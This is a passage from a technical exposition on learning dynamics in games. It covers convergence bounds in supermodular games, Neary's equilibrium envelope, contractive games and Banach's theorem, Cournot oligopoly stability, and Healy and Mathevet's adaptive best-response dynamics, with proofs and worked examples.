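The proof is by induction on k. The case k = 0 holds because every profile lies between the lowest and the highest. Suppose that play stays between l(k−1) and h(k−1) from date T_{k−1} on. Apply A6 with T = T_{k−1}, and let T_k be the date T′ it provides. For any t ≥ T_k, the recent range lies between l(k−1) and h(k−1). Widening a range can only add undominated responses, so m(t) lies in the interval spanned by the undominated responses to everything between l(k−1) and h(k−1). By the lemma, this interval runs from β⁻(l(k−1)) to β⁺(h(k−1)), which are l(k) and h(k).

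Each round of deletion therefore corresponds to a stage of the learning process. Even players who know nothing about dominance stop using the actions deleted in the first round, because no play could justify them. Once everyone has stopped and the memory of those actions has faded, the actions deleted in the second round are no longer justified either.

Milgrom and Roberts derive two corollaries from the convergence of h(k) and l(k) to the largest and smallest equilibria. In every supermodular game, the lim sup of play is no higher than the largest equilibrium and the lim inf is no lower than the smallest, so any excursions outside these bounds eventually become arbitrarily small. In a finite game, play eventually stays between the two equilibria permanently, because h(k) can fall and l(k) can rise only finitely many times. With n players who each have K numerical actions, h(k) reaches the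 largest equilibrium after at most n(K − 1) steps.

If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, every adaptive dynamic converges to it from every starting point, and in a finite game play eventually equals it exactly, so proving uniqueness also proves convergence. Milgrom and Roberts prove uniqueness for price competition with logit or constant-elasticity demand using a condition on second derivatives. Write uᵢ for player i's payoff and aⱼ for player j's action. A smooth supermodular game in which each player chooses a single number has only one equilibrium if, for every player i, the sum of ∂²uᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ over all players j, including i, is negative everywhere.

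To see why, suppose that the smallest and largest equilibria differ, and let i be the player whose action differs most between them, by an amount g. As all players move along a straight line from the smallest to the largest, the others' actions rise by at most g. The cross derivatives of player i's payoff are nonnegative, so player i's marginal payoff changes by at most g times the average of the sum along the line, which is negative. But player i could raise their action at the smallest equilibrium and chooses not to, so the marginal payoff there is at most zero. Player i could lower their action at the largest and chooses not to, so the marginal payoff there is at least zero, which contradicts the fall. In the linear game the two second derivatives are −2 and 2α, so the condition holds exactly when α is below 1.

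Milgrom and Roberts also apply the theorem to a firm run by several managers who all have the firm's profit as their payoff and whose decisions complement one another. The firm's optimum is one equilibrium. Managers who merely adapt to each other's recent decisions will reach it without explicit coordination if it is the only equilibrium, but they may settle at a worse one if there are others.

### Players who experiment

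Players sometimes try an action just to see what happens, and that action need not be a justified response. If they never stop experimenting, they can violate A6, because somebody may still make an unjustified choice after any date T′. Milgrom and Roberts address this in a footnote about an earlier model by Fudenberg and Kreps, in which players experiment infinitely often, at isolated dates. If we drop those dates, the remaining process satisfies A6 with probability one. In a finite supermodular game, play outside those dates therefore almost surely ends up between the smallest and largest equilibria.

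The experiments have to become rare. If a player experiments in round t with probability 1/t, we expect about 7.5 experiments in the first thousand rounds and 14.4 in the first million. They never stop, but their share of the history tends to zero, and so does their influence on anyone who forecasts from that history. Experiments at a constant rate keep influencing forecasts. If both firms in the price duopoly charge 12 in a randomly chosen 5 percent of rounds and otherwise best respond to the rival's average price, their ordinary price settles at about 4.13, above the equilibrium price of 4, because the experiments raise the average each firm responds to.

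The footnote also extends the theorem to players who may not know the other players' payoffs or possible actions, or even how many other players there are. If they experiment with their own actions and otherwise choose the one that has done best on average, their behaviour satisfies A6 along the same kind of subsequence. Milgrom and Roberts developed the theory for general games in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games* (1991).

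### What the bounds leave open

The theorem can hold without ruling out any profile. In the linear game with α = 2 and best responses cut off at ±100, the outer equilibria are (−100, −100) and (100, 100), so every possible profile lies within the bounds.

The middle equilibrium, (0, 0), is a poor prediction even though it lies within them. If both players start at 1, the Cournot dynamic doubles their actions every round and reaches (100, 100) in round 8. Under fictitious play, both players choose t in round t, so they reach (100, 100) in round 100. From (−1, −1), play reaches the opposite corner, (−100, −100), in the same way. Healy and Mathevet use this example to argue against supermodularity as a criterion for stability. They describe Cournot play that starts away from the middle as converging monotonically to one of the corners, which is true if both players start on the same side of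 zero. But from (1, −1), play goes to (−2, 2), then (4, −4), and ends up alternating between (100, −100) and (−100, 100).

The outer equilibria also depend on the limits the modeller chooses. With limits of ±1000, they move to ±1000. Without limits, (0, 0) is the only equilibrium, and the Cournot dynamic diverges unless it starts there. Neither the theorem nor the deletion argument applies to the game without limits.

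Even when the bounds are close together, play between them need not converge. The smallest example is a matching game in which two players each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices agree and 0 if they differ. The game is supermodular, and its pure equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If play starts at (0, 1), simultaneous best responses alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever, and both players earn 0 in every round.

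The players' long-run frequencies need not correspond to an equilibrium either. Fudenberg and Kreps construct an example for matching pennies that also works in the matching game. Each player assigns equal probability to every action the other has used in at least ten percent of past rounds. Both players are then always indifferent, and we can suppose they break the tie by playing 1 in every third round and 0 otherwise. They match every time, but the frequencies of 1 and 0 tend to one third and two thirds, whereas in the mixed equilibrium both are one half. Stronger conclusions require a more specific rule. For example, there are results on convergence to a particular equilibrium for fictitious play and for best responses with random errors.

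The cycle in the matching game requires two players who move at once. If a single number x in [0, 1] is repeatedly updated to f(x), with f increasing, it always converges, because if the first step is upwards, no later step is downwards, and vice versa. *A Result on Convergence of Sequences of Iterations* generalises this to some mappings in several dimensions. Its applications include best-response dynamics in Crawford and Sobel's model of communication between an informed and an uninformed party, and in some versions of Hotelling's model of competition over location.

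Theorem 8 also gives no rate of convergence, because A6 sets no limit on the delay between T and T′. The table shows how much this delay affects the speed of convergence in the price duopoly. For each rule, it gives the round of play from which both prices lie within the bounds left by four and five rounds of deletion, whatever the opening prices between 0 and 12. The bounds are 3.98 and 4.03 after four rounds of deletion, and 3.996 and 4.008 after five. Five-period best response begins after five opening rounds of play, and the other rules begin after one. Under the third rule, each firm in round t best responds to the price its rival charged in round √t, rounded down.

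| Rule | Within the fourth bounds from round | Within the fifth bounds from round |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 5 | 6 |
| Five-period best response | 18 | 21 |
| Response to round √t | 256 | 65,536 |
| Fictitious play | 293 | about 1,850 |

The third rule is absurd, but it satisfies A6 with T′ = T² for any T above 1, and even slower rules also satisfy A6. Knowing that people's behaviour is adaptive is therefore not enough to predict when play will be near equilibrium, and we have to know more about how they learn.

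### Bounds that depend on the starting point

Theorem 8 gives the same bounds for every starting point. These bounds cannot be narrower than the distance between the outer equilibria, because play that starts at an equilibrium may stay there. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, uses the starting profile m(0) to find narrower bounds for the Cournot dynamic. The result requires β⁻ and β⁺ to be continuous.

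The upper bound comes from iterating β⁺ from m(0). A player with several best responses cannot choose one above the highest, so these iterates lie above all Cournot play that starts from m(0). They may not converge, but they have a lim sup, b. The iterates eventually lie below profiles arbitrarily close to b, so their successors eventually lie below profiles close to β⁺(b). Hence β⁺(b) is at least as high as b. Iterating β⁺ from b therefore gives a rising sequence, and by continuity its limit is an equilibrium. The same construction with β⁻ and the lim inf gives an equilibrium below. Olszewski proves that no tighter pair of equilibria can bound all Cournot play from m(0) in this way.

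Olszewski's bounds can be much tighter than those in Theorem 8. In one of his examples, two workers choose efforts between 0 and 1, their joint output is the smaller of the two efforts, and each pays a cost of c per unit of effort, with c between 0 and 1. The best response to any effort is to match it, so every profile with equal efforts is an equilibrium and the bounds in Theorem 8 are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the workers start at (0.3, 0.5), Olszewski's bounds are (0.3, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). Play then alternates between (0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3) forever, so each worker's effort keeps returning to both bounds and never converges. In the linear game with α = 2, Olszewski's bounds are both (100, 100) from a start at (1, 1), but they are still the two corners from a start at (1, −1).

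Olszewski shows that if simultaneous best responses alternate between two profiles in a finite two-player game with strategic complements, the players' lower actions form one equilibrium and their higher actions form another. Such a game with only one equilibrium therefore has no two-round cycles.

When best responses are single-valued, anyone who knows the payoffs can compute the Cournot path from m(0). Olszewski's result then adds that the path stays close to equilibria even when it never reaches one. The continuity requirement also excludes some supermodular games, including some with continuous payoffs. In one of these, the upper construction stops at a profile from which the highest best responses jump up again. Olszewski notes that the bounds extend to the wider class of adaptive dynamics, but proves them only for best-response sequences.

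Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, drops the assumption that all players move at the same time. The paper considers supermodular games with finitely many players, two actions (0 and 1) for each player, and unique best responses. Neary uses two artificial processes, each of which moves in only one direction. In *contagion up*, players at 0 switch to 1 one at a time if they prefer it, until no one else wants to switch up. *Contagion down* allows only switches from 1 to 0. Up(m) and Down(m) denote the profiles where these processes stop when they start from m. The order of switches doesn't affect where they stop, because in a supermodular game one player's switch never removes another's reason to switch in the same direction.

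Running the two processes in succession always ends at an equilibrium. Once contagion down has removed every reason to switch down, upward switches cannot create a new one, so Up(Down(m)) is an equilibrium, and so is Down(Up(m)) by the same argument in reverse. The first is never higher than the second. Neary calls the set of equilibria between them, including the two endpoints, the *equilibrium envelope* of m, and proves two main results about it:

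- Suppose that players revise one at a time, and that at each step some player who is not best responding switches. Among the equilibria that play can reach from m, for any order of moves, Up(Down(m)) is the smallest and Down(Up(m)) the largest.
- Suppose that any group of players, whether one player, all of them or some number in between, simultaneously best respond to m. The envelope of the new profile then lies within the envelope of m.

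The proof of the second result starts with a player who is at 1 in Down(m). This player prefers 1 there, and so also prefers 1 at m, where the others are at least as high. Every such player is still at 1 after any round of best responses to m, so the new profile m′ is at least as high as Down(m). Contagion down from m′ therefore cannot end lower than Down(m), and so Up(Down(m′)) is at least as high as Up(Down(m)). The same argument with the directions reversed shows that the upper endpoint cannot rise.

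Best responses can thus rule out equilibria but never bring them back. Each time the envelope shrinks, its two endpoints agree on the action of at least one more player. With n players, the envelope can therefore shrink at most n times, after which it stays fixed even if play keeps changing. In the matching game, the envelope of (0, 1) contains both pure equilibria. It never shrinks if both players keep switching together, but it collapses to a single equilibrium as soon as only one of them switches.

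Neary illustrates the results with six players in a network. Player 2 is linked to players 3, 4 and 6, player 4 is also linked to player 5, and player 6 is also linked to player 1. Each player prefers 1 if more than 60 percent of their neighbours choose 1, and prefers 0 otherwise. There are four equilibria: everybody at 0, everybody at 1, only players 2, 3, 4 and 5 at 1, and only players 1, 2, 3 and 6 at 1. If play starts with players 1 and 3 at 0 and the rest at 1, the envelope contains all four equilibria, and which one play reaches depends on who moves first.

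| First player to revise | Smallest reachable equilibrium afterwards | Largest reachable equilibrium afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, to 1 | All at 1 | All at 1 |
| Player 3, to 1 | Players 2, 3, 4 and 5 at 1 | All at 1 |
| Player 6, to 0 | All at 0 | Players 2, 3, 4 and 5 at 1 |

Not every equilibrium inside an envelope is reachable. From the same start, players who revise one at a time can never reach the equilibrium in which only players 1, 2, 3 and 6 are at 1. Player 4 would have to switch to 0, which requires player 2 to switch to 0 first. Player 2 will do that only while player 3 is still at 0. Player 3 then stays at 0 because its only neighbour, player 2, is at 0. Once player 4 has also switched to 0, player 2 never returns to 1.

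According to Neary, both main results extend to games with more than two actions, provided that each player's actions are totally ordered and best responses are unique. The results assume that players respond to the current profile, so they do not extend to all adaptive dynamics. Suppose two players in the matching game best respond to the average of the last three rounds, and their history is (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1). The envelope of the current profile contains only (1, 1), but the average is one third, so both players choose 0 next and the envelope becomes (0, 0) alone. Only the bounds in Theorem 8 still apply to players with longer memories.

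## Contractive games

In the linear game with α = −0.5, each player's best response falls when the other's action rises. Cournot play moves from (80, 40) to (−20, −40), then (20, 10), then (−5, −10), and approaches (0, 0) because each response is half as large as the action that prompted it. Contraction generalizes this limit on the size of responses. Best responses may rise, fall or do both as others' actions increase, so the condition can hold in games that no reordering of actions makes supermodular, such as competition among three firms that each respond weakly to the others.

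### Distance and contraction

A *metric* d assigns a distance to every pair of profiles. The distance must be positive between different profiles, zero between a profile and itself, and the same in both directions. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third profile is never shorter than going directly. One example is the largest difference in any player's action, which puts (80, 40) and (20, 30) at a distance of 60. We could also add the differences, which gives 70, or use the straight-line distance, which gives about 60.8.

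A metric space is *complete* if every sequence whose terms eventually stay arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Closed intervals are complete, but the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 removed is not, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... has no limit in it. Completeness of a lattice is a different property. The real line is a complete metric space but not a complete lattice, so contractive games may have unbounded action sets.

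A function β from a complete metric space to itself is a *contraction* with modulus ξ < 1 if

d(β(m), β(m′)) ≤ ξ d(m, m′) for all profiles m and m′.

A game is contractive if each player always has a single best response and the best-response function β is a contraction. In the linear game, the modulus is |α| under all three distances above.

### Banach's theorem

Banach's theorem states that a contraction on a nonempty complete metric space has exactly one fixed point, and that repeated application of the function leads there from any starting point. For a contractive game, this means that there is exactly one Nash equilibrium and that Cournot play always converges to it. The proof, which *Economic Networks* (2022) presents as a series of short exercises, follows Cournot play from an arbitrary profile m(0), with m(t+1) = β(m(t)):

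1. Let D be the distance from m(0) to m(1). Each step is at most ξ times as long as the one before, so the step from m(t) to m(t+1) is at most ξ^t D.
2. By the triangle inequality, all play after round t lies within ξ^t D (1 + ξ + ξ² + …) = ξ^t D/(1 − ξ) of m(t). This bound tends to zero, so by completeness play has a limit m*.
3. A contraction is continuous. Taking limits on both sides of m(t+1) = β(m(t)) gives m* = β(m*), so m* is a Nash equilibrium.
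4. If m** were another equilibrium, the distance between m* and m** would equal the distance between their best responses, which is at most ξ times as large. The distance must therefore be zero.

Applying the definition t times to m(0) and m* also gives the speed of convergence:

d(m(t), m*) ≤ ξ^t d(m(0), m*).

When play in the linear game with α = 0.5 starts at (80, 40), the largest error is 80, then 40, 20 and 10, exactly as the bound allows. Cutting the error to one hundredth of its initial size takes at most 7 rounds if ξ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. An observer who doesn't know the equilibrium can use step 2 to bound its distance from the starting point. The first move from (80, 40) has length 60, so the equilibrium lies within 60/(1 − 0.5) = 120 of that point.

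### Why one factor has to work everywhere

A game can have no equilibrium even if best responses always bring profiles closer together. Suppose two players choose nonnegative numbers, and the best response to an action x is x + e^(−x). The slope of this function, 1 − e^(−x), is always below 1, so the responses to two different actions are closer together than the actions themselves. But each player's best response is always higher than the other's action, so there is no equilibrium. If both players start at 0 and best respond each round, they move to 1, 1.37, 1.62 and 1.82, reach about 4.6 after a hundred rounds and 6.9 after a thousand, and keep rising without limit. The slope comes arbitrarily close to 1 at high actions, so no single ξ below 1 bounds it everywhere.

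If the set of profiles is closed, bounded and finite-dimensional, a function that brings every two points closer together has exactly one fixed point, according to the survey *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces* (2015). But the bound on the speed of convergence no longer holds. For example, let actions lie between 0 and 1 and let the best response to x be x/(1 + x), whose slope is 1 at x = 0 and smaller elsewhere. Starting from (1, 1), both players move to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. They need 99 rounds to reach 1/100 and another 9,900 to reach 1/10,000.

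### Tests on the slopes

If best responses are differentiable, we can check for contraction using the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the slope of player i's best response with respect to player j's action. The game is contractive if some matrix norm, which measures the size of this matrix, stays below a fixed bound smaller than 1 at all profiles. This result is a lemma of Healy and Mathevet that rests on work by Conlisk from 1973.

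The simplest version sums the absolute values in each row. If every row sum is at most ξ < 1 at every profile, then along the straight line from m′ to m, player i's best response changes by at most ξ times the largest change in any player's action, so β is a contraction under the largest-difference metric. The row sum is the most that one player's response can move when the others each move by one unit. Summing the absolute values in each column instead corresponds to the metric that sums the differences. A column sum is the most that all the responses together can move when one player moves by one unit.

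The set of profiles must be convex so that the straight line stays inside it. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3, and each player's best response is 0 if the other's number is in the lower range and 3 if it is in the upper range. The best responses have zero slope everywhere, but (0, 0) and (3, 3) are both equilibria.

The tests also depend on the units used to measure actions, although the units don't affect whether play converges. Suppose player 1's best response is 2m₂ and player 2's is 0.3m₁. The row sums are 2 and 0.3, so the row test fails, and so does the column test. If we measure player 1's action in units 2.5 times as large, the slopes become 0.8 and 0.75, and the game passes both tests. With two players and constant slopes, suitable units exist whenever the product of the slopes is below 1 in absolute value, and here it is 0.6.

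For more players, let T be the matrix of each slope's largest absolute value. If all the eigenvalues of T are below 1 in absolute value, we can choose units for the actions that make every row sum below 1. One way is to divide each player's action by the corresponding component of w = (I − T)⁻¹**1**, where I is the identity matrix and **1** is a vector of ones. This works because Tw = w − **1**, which is smaller than w in every component.

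Su and van der Schaar (2010), in *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games*, use a similar test for transmitters that each divide limited power among several frequency channels. The power limits generally prevent the action sets from being lattices, so convergence results for supermodular games don't apply directly. The sets are still closed and convex, which is enough for a contraction argument. The matrix T contains the strongest interference on any channel for each pair of transmitters, and best responses converge if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. If N transmitters all interfere with one another equally, this condition holds when each interference coefficient is below 1/(N − 1). For other games of this form, where effects may differ in sign, their general condition lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/2. The threshold is lower because a user whose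 total is fixed must do less on one channel to do more on another, so effects with different signs can add up instead of offsetting each other.

If best responses are linear, Cournot play converges from every starting point exactly when the eigenvalues of the slope matrix itself are all below 1 in absolute value, and β is then a contraction under some norm. For nonlinear best responses, Hefti (2014) shows in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models* that the same condition at an equilibrium makes β a contraction in some neighbourhood of that equilibrium. Play that starts farther away may not converge to it.

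### The dominant diagonal

We can often check the row test without solving for best responses. At a best response inside the action set, player i's marginal payoff ∂uᵢ/∂mᵢ is zero. Differentiating this condition shows that the slope with respect to player j's action is

−(∂²uᵢ/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ) / (∂²uᵢ/∂mᵢ²).

If payoffs are strictly concave in a player's own action, the row sums are below 1 exactly when

Σ_{j≠i} |∂²uᵢ/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ| < |∂²uᵢ/∂mᵢ²| for every player i.

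This *dominant-diagonal* condition requires a player's own action to affect their marginal payoff more than all the other players' actions do together. In the price duopoly, the two sides are 1 and 4. If the cross derivatives are nonnegative, it is the condition that Milgrom and Roberts use to prove uniqueness in smooth supermodular games. The absolute values extend it to cross derivatives of either sign. Hefti notes that the condition is equivalent to the row test only when each player chooses a single number. When each player's action has several components, the dominant-diagonal condition is more demanding.

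Hefti cites Hadar's 1966 article on oligopoly as an early use of conditions of this kind in economics. For convergence in discrete rounds, Dindoš and Mezzetti's *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games* (2006) cites Gabay and Moulin's 1980 paper on the uniqueness and stability of Nash equilibria and Moulin's *Dominance solvability and Cournot stability* (1984). Moulin's 1984 paper also connects convergence with the deletion of dominated actions.

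Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, had already proved uniqueness from a different condition on second derivatives. Let G be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²uᵢ/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ. In its simplest form, Rosen's sufficient condition is that G + Gᵀ is negative definite. Rosen models play out of equilibrium with differential equations, in which strategies change continuously instead of jumping to best responses. Su and van der Schaar point out that Rosen's condition does not guarantee that best responses converge, for example in Cournot oligopoly.

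### Cournot oligopoly with more firms

The Cournot game with zero costs and a price of 12 minus total output extends to any number of firms n. The slope of each firm's best response with respect to any other firm's output is still −1/2, and each firm produces 12/(n + 1) in equilibrium.

The slope matrix has two different eigenvalues. If one firm produces a unit more and another a unit less, the other firms don't react, and in the next round the difference between the two is half as large. This gives the eigenvalue 1/2, which occurs n − 1 times. If all firms produce a unit more, each firm's best response falls by (n − 1)/2, so the remaining eigenvalue is −(n − 1)/2, which is −1/2 for two firms, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. The table shows Cournot play when every firm starts 0.1 above its equilibrium output.

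| Round | Two firms (equilibrium 4) | Three firms (equilibrium 3) | Four firms (equilibrium 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 2.9 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4.025 | 3.1 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 3.988 | 2.9 | 2.063 |
| 5 | 4.006 | 3.1 | 2.906 |

When the firms produce too much, each one cuts back as if the others won't, so total output falls too far. With three firms, the overshoot is as large as the original error, so they converge only if their total output starts at the equilibrium level. For example, from (1, 3, 5), which adds up to the equilibrium total of 9, play goes to (2, 3, 4) and then (2.5, 3, 3.5). With four firms, the error grows by half each round until outputs reach zero in round 10. Since quantities can't be negative, all four firms then alternate between 0 and 6 forever.

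Theocharis published the result in 1960. As Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) summarise it, the equilibrium is stable with two sellers, play oscillates with three, and the equilibrium is unstable with four or more. Puu (2008) points out in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* that Palander had made the same argument about twenty years earlier and had presented much of it at a conference in 1936.

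The result casts doubt on the idea that adding competitors leads smoothly from monopoly to perfect competition. Puu attributes the problem to the assumption of constant marginal costs, which puts no limit on the size of each new firm. In Puu's model, the equilibrium remains stable if firms' capacity limits shrink as the number of firms grows.

A simpler cost function, in which a firm's marginal cost is c times its output, shows why. The firm's best response is then (12 − the others' total output)/(2 + c), and the eigenvalue is −(n − 1)/(2 + c). If n firms share a fixed amount of equipment, each firm's marginal cost rises more steeply as n grows. With c = n, the eigenvalue is −(n − 1)/(n + 2), which is below 1 in absolute value for any n.

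Rosen's condition holds in the original game for every n. The matrix G has −2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so its eigenvalues are −1 and −(n + 1). The equilibrium is therefore unique, and play converges to it if firms continuously adjust output in the direction that raises their profit. Play fails to converge when firms jump all the way to their best responses. If each firm moves only a fraction λ of the way, the eigenvalue −(n − 1)/2 becomes 1 − λ(n + 1)/2, and play converges if λ is below 4/(n + 1). This limit is 0.8 for four firms and 0.4 for nine.

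### When firms move in turn

Play also converges if firms move one at a time and each sees what the others have done. Three firms that start at zero and take turns choose 6, 3 and 1.5 in the first pass, 3.75, 3.38 and 2.44 in the second, and 3.09, 3.23 and 2.84 in the third, instead of alternating between 0 and 6.

Taking turns works for any number of firms. Consider the function 12Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ² − Σ_{i<j} qᵢqⱼ, where qᵢ is firm i's output. When a single firm changes its output, this function changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit, which makes the game a *potential game*. A firm that moves alone to its best response therefore never lowers the function. Since the function is strictly concave and its maximum is the equilibrium, firms that keep taking turns approach the equilibrium. When all firms move together, each firm's change would raise the function on its own, but the combined change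 can overshoot the maximum.

Hefti studies turn-taking more generally in symmetric games with N players. If each player chooses a single number and all slopes at a symmetric equilibrium equal α, simultaneous best responses converge locally when α lies between −1/(N − 1) and 1/(N − 1). Under turn-taking, the lower limit falls to −1 and the upper limit stays the same. Hefti derives this range for up to four players and finds it numerically for more. In these symmetric games, turn-taking helps only when players respond in the opposite direction to one another. In asymmetric games, it can destabilise an equilibrium that is stable under simultaneous moves. This cannot happen if the game passes the row test, because each player who moves then ends up with an error of at most ξ times the largest current error.

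Firms can also respond out of sync because they reason differently. Hefti considers a single player who predicts the best responses the others will play next and responds to those, while everyone else responds to the previous round. In the Cournot game, this changes the eigenvalue from −(n − 1)/2 to (3 − n)/4, so simultaneous play converges with up to six firms instead of two. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) similarly finds that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can enlarge the range of parameters for which the equilibrium is stable.

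Dindoš and Mezzetti's learning rule requires much less of the players, who don't need to know their own best responses. In each round, one randomly chosen player tries a random action and keeps it only if it increases their payoff. Dindoš and Mezzetti study games in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and the sum of all actions, and best-response slopes are above −1. Cournot oligopoly is one of these games if the gap between price and marginal cost shrinks as a firm produces more. Play converges to an equilibrium in almost all such games in which the slopes are all positive or all negative at each equilibrium that is stable under a related continuous process. Dindoš and Mezzetti also construct a two-player game in which the slopes have opposite signs at the only equilibrium and play does not converge.

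### The choice of metric

The definition of a contractive game allows any metric that makes the space of profiles complete, so a game that fails the test under one metric may pass under another, as the game with slopes 2 and 0.3 shows. *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) gives a harder example, the power method for finding a matrix's principal eigenvector. The method converges from almost every start, but it is not a contraction under any of the usual ℓp norms, which include the three distances above. The paper gives a different metric under which the method is a contraction.

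Converses to Banach's theorem show that if repeated application of a function converges regularly enough, some metric makes the function a contraction. Bessaga proved in 1959 that if a function and each of its iterates have a unique fixed point, then for any factor between 0 and 1 some complete metric makes the function a contraction with that factor. But closeness in Bessaga's metric may be unrelated to ordinary closeness. Meyers's 1967 theorem provides a metric that has the same convergent sequences as the original. It applies to a continuous function on a compact space if repeated application leads to the same fixed point from every start and shrinks some whole neighbourhood of that point to it. Daskalakis and colleagues extend this result to many unbounded spaces, and their metric also gives a bound on the number of rounds needed to get close to the fixed point in the original distance.

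Failing one or more norm tests is therefore not evidence that Cournot play diverges. A second equilibrium or a cycle is enough to show that a game is not contractive under any metric. If β were a contraction, β applied twice would also be a contraction and would have only one fixed point. But both profiles on a two-round cycle are fixed points of β applied twice. The three-firm Cournot game has such cycles, so no metric makes it contractive.

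The converses are less useful for proving convergence, because constructing the metric usually requires already knowing that play converges. The modulus can also be a misleading measure of how fast play converges. When the best response to x is x/(1 + x), play approaches zero very slowly. But if we define the distance between actions x and y as |2^(−1/x) − 2^(−1/y)|, with 2^(−1/0) taken to be 0, each round cuts the distance to equilibrium exactly in half. An action of 0.01 is then only 2^(−100) away from equilibrium. The wider class of learning rules that converge in contractive games also depends on the metric, because its definition refers to distances from equilibrium.

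Different games may also need different metrics. *Weakly contractive iterated function systems and beyond* (2020) notes that, in general, no single metric makes several functions contractions at the same time. This matters if payoffs change between rounds. Suppose player 1's slope is 2 and player 2's is 0.3 in odd rounds, and the reverse in even rounds. Each game is contractive and has its equilibrium at (0, 0). But play that starts at (1, 1) goes to (2, 0.3), (0.09, 4), (8, 0.027) and (0.0081, 16), and diverges.

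### Games that are nearly contractive

Real players round numbers, misjudge what others have done and have payoffs that differ from the model. If the resulting errors are small, a contraction limits their total effect. Suppose play in each round is within δ of β(m), where m is the previous round's profile and β is a contraction with equilibrium m*. If the distance from m* is currently e, it will be at most ξe + δ in the next round. Repeating this gives a long-run distance of at most

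δ/(1 − ξ).

An error of 1 in each round can therefore keep play up to 2 away from equilibrium if ξ is 0.5, and up to 100 away if ξ is 0.99.

*Robustness of Dynamics in Games* (Arefizadeh, Etesami and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea by splitting the function that maps one round to the next into a contraction and a remainder. The paper's bound depends only on the long-run size of the errors. If players start with poor estimates of the others' actions but the estimates become accurate over time, the errors tend to zero and play converges to m*. The paper applies the approach to games with discrete action sets, to perturbed payoffs and to Cournot duopoly.

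If players of the linear game with α = 0.5 can choose only whole numbers, rounding adds an error of at most 0.5. By the bound, play still ends up within 1 of the original equilibrium, (0, 0), but it need not converge, and the equilibrium is no longer unique. Before rounding, the best response to 1 is 0.5, which is equally far from 0 and 1. If players round it up, they can stay at (1, 1) forever or alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

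The bound is in terms of errors in actions, which can be much larger than the payoff changes that cause them. With the payoff −(mᵢ − α mⱼ)², an action a distance x from the best response earns x² less than the best response. A perturbation that changes each payoff by at most η can therefore make that action optimal only if x² ≤ 2η, so the error δ is at most √(2η). Payoff changes of 0.02 can shift best responses by as much as 0.2, and with α = 0.5 play ends up within 0.4 of equilibrium. If payoffs are flatter around the best response, the same payoff changes can move play much farther.

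## Adaptive best-response dynamics and what contraction guarantees

Banach's theorem covers players who all respond to the previous round. Healy and Mathevet extend its conclusion to a class of learning rules called adaptive best-response (ABR) dynamics. This class is the counterpart for contractive games of condition A6 for supermodular games, but it limits how far play may be from the equilibrium, while A6 limits how high or low play may be.

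### From recent history to permitted play

Let m* be the equilibrium of a contractive game, and let P(T, t) again be the history of play from date T until just before t. The *ball* of radius r around m* contains every profile at a distance of at most r from m*. The definition builds up as follows:

1. Find the smallest ball around m* that contains P(T, t). Its radius is the distance of the recent profile farthest from equilibrium.
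2. Find the best response to every profile in this ball, including profiles that nobody has played.
3. Find the smallest ball around m* that contains all these best responses.
4. Require m(t) to lie in this last ball.

A learning rule is an ABR dynamic if, for every T, there is a later T′ such that m(t) meets the requirement at every date t ≥ T′. If players randomise, every profile they might play must meet it. T and T′ have the same roles as in A6.

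In the linear game with α = 0.5, suppose the players have chosen (40, 10) and (20, −30) since date T, and let the distance be the largest difference in any player's action. The farther profile is 40 away from (0, 0), so the ball contains every profile with both actions between −40 and 40. The best responses to these profiles are all the profiles with both actions between −20 and 20, and the players may choose any of them. Player 1 may therefore play 20, although the best responses to player 2's recent actions lie between −15 and 5.

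The definition refers to m*, which the players need not know. An analyst uses the definition to test a rule, while a player following the rule may only average some past actions and respond to the average. Because the definition depends on m*, a rule can belong to the class in one contractive game and not in another.

The Cournot dynamic is always an adaptive best-response dynamic, with T′ = T + 1. So is k-period best response, with T′ = T + k, if the average of several profiles in a ball also lies in the ball. This condition holds for every distance that comes from a norm, but not for every metric.

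### Theorem 1

Healy and Mathevet prove that in a contractive game every adaptive best-response (ABR) dynamic converges to the unique equilibrium, m*. In the proof, the error in round t is the distance between that round's profile, m(t), and m*.

1. Since m* is the best response to itself, the best response to any profile within r of m* is within ξr of m*. The definition therefore implies that, from T′ on, the error in each round is at most ξ times the largest error since T.
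2. Apply this with T = 1, call the resulting date T₁, and let r be the largest error before T₁. The error in round T₁ is at most ξr, so r is still the largest error so far. The same reasoning then applies to the next round, and so on. From T₁ on, no error exceeds ξr.
3. Apply the definition again with T = T₁. All errors since T₁ are at most ξr, so there is a date T₂ from which no error exceeds ξ²r.
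4. Continuing in this way gives dates T₃, T₄ and so on, with errors of at most ξᵏr from T_k on. These bounds tend to zero.

Healy and Mathevet compare successive stretches of play directly and do not spell out the induction in step 2. The induction is needed because the recent history keeps growing, so errors within a stretch could in principle compound.

The proof requires less than contraction, because it uses only the distances from best responses to m*, not the distances between best responses. For example, suppose two players choose actions between −1 and 1, and each player's best response to the other's action x is 0.9x·cos(10x). The slope of this function exceeds 7 in absolute value at some points, so the game fails the usual tests for contraction. But the best response is at most 0.9 times as far from zero as x, so every ABR dynamic converges to (0, 0).

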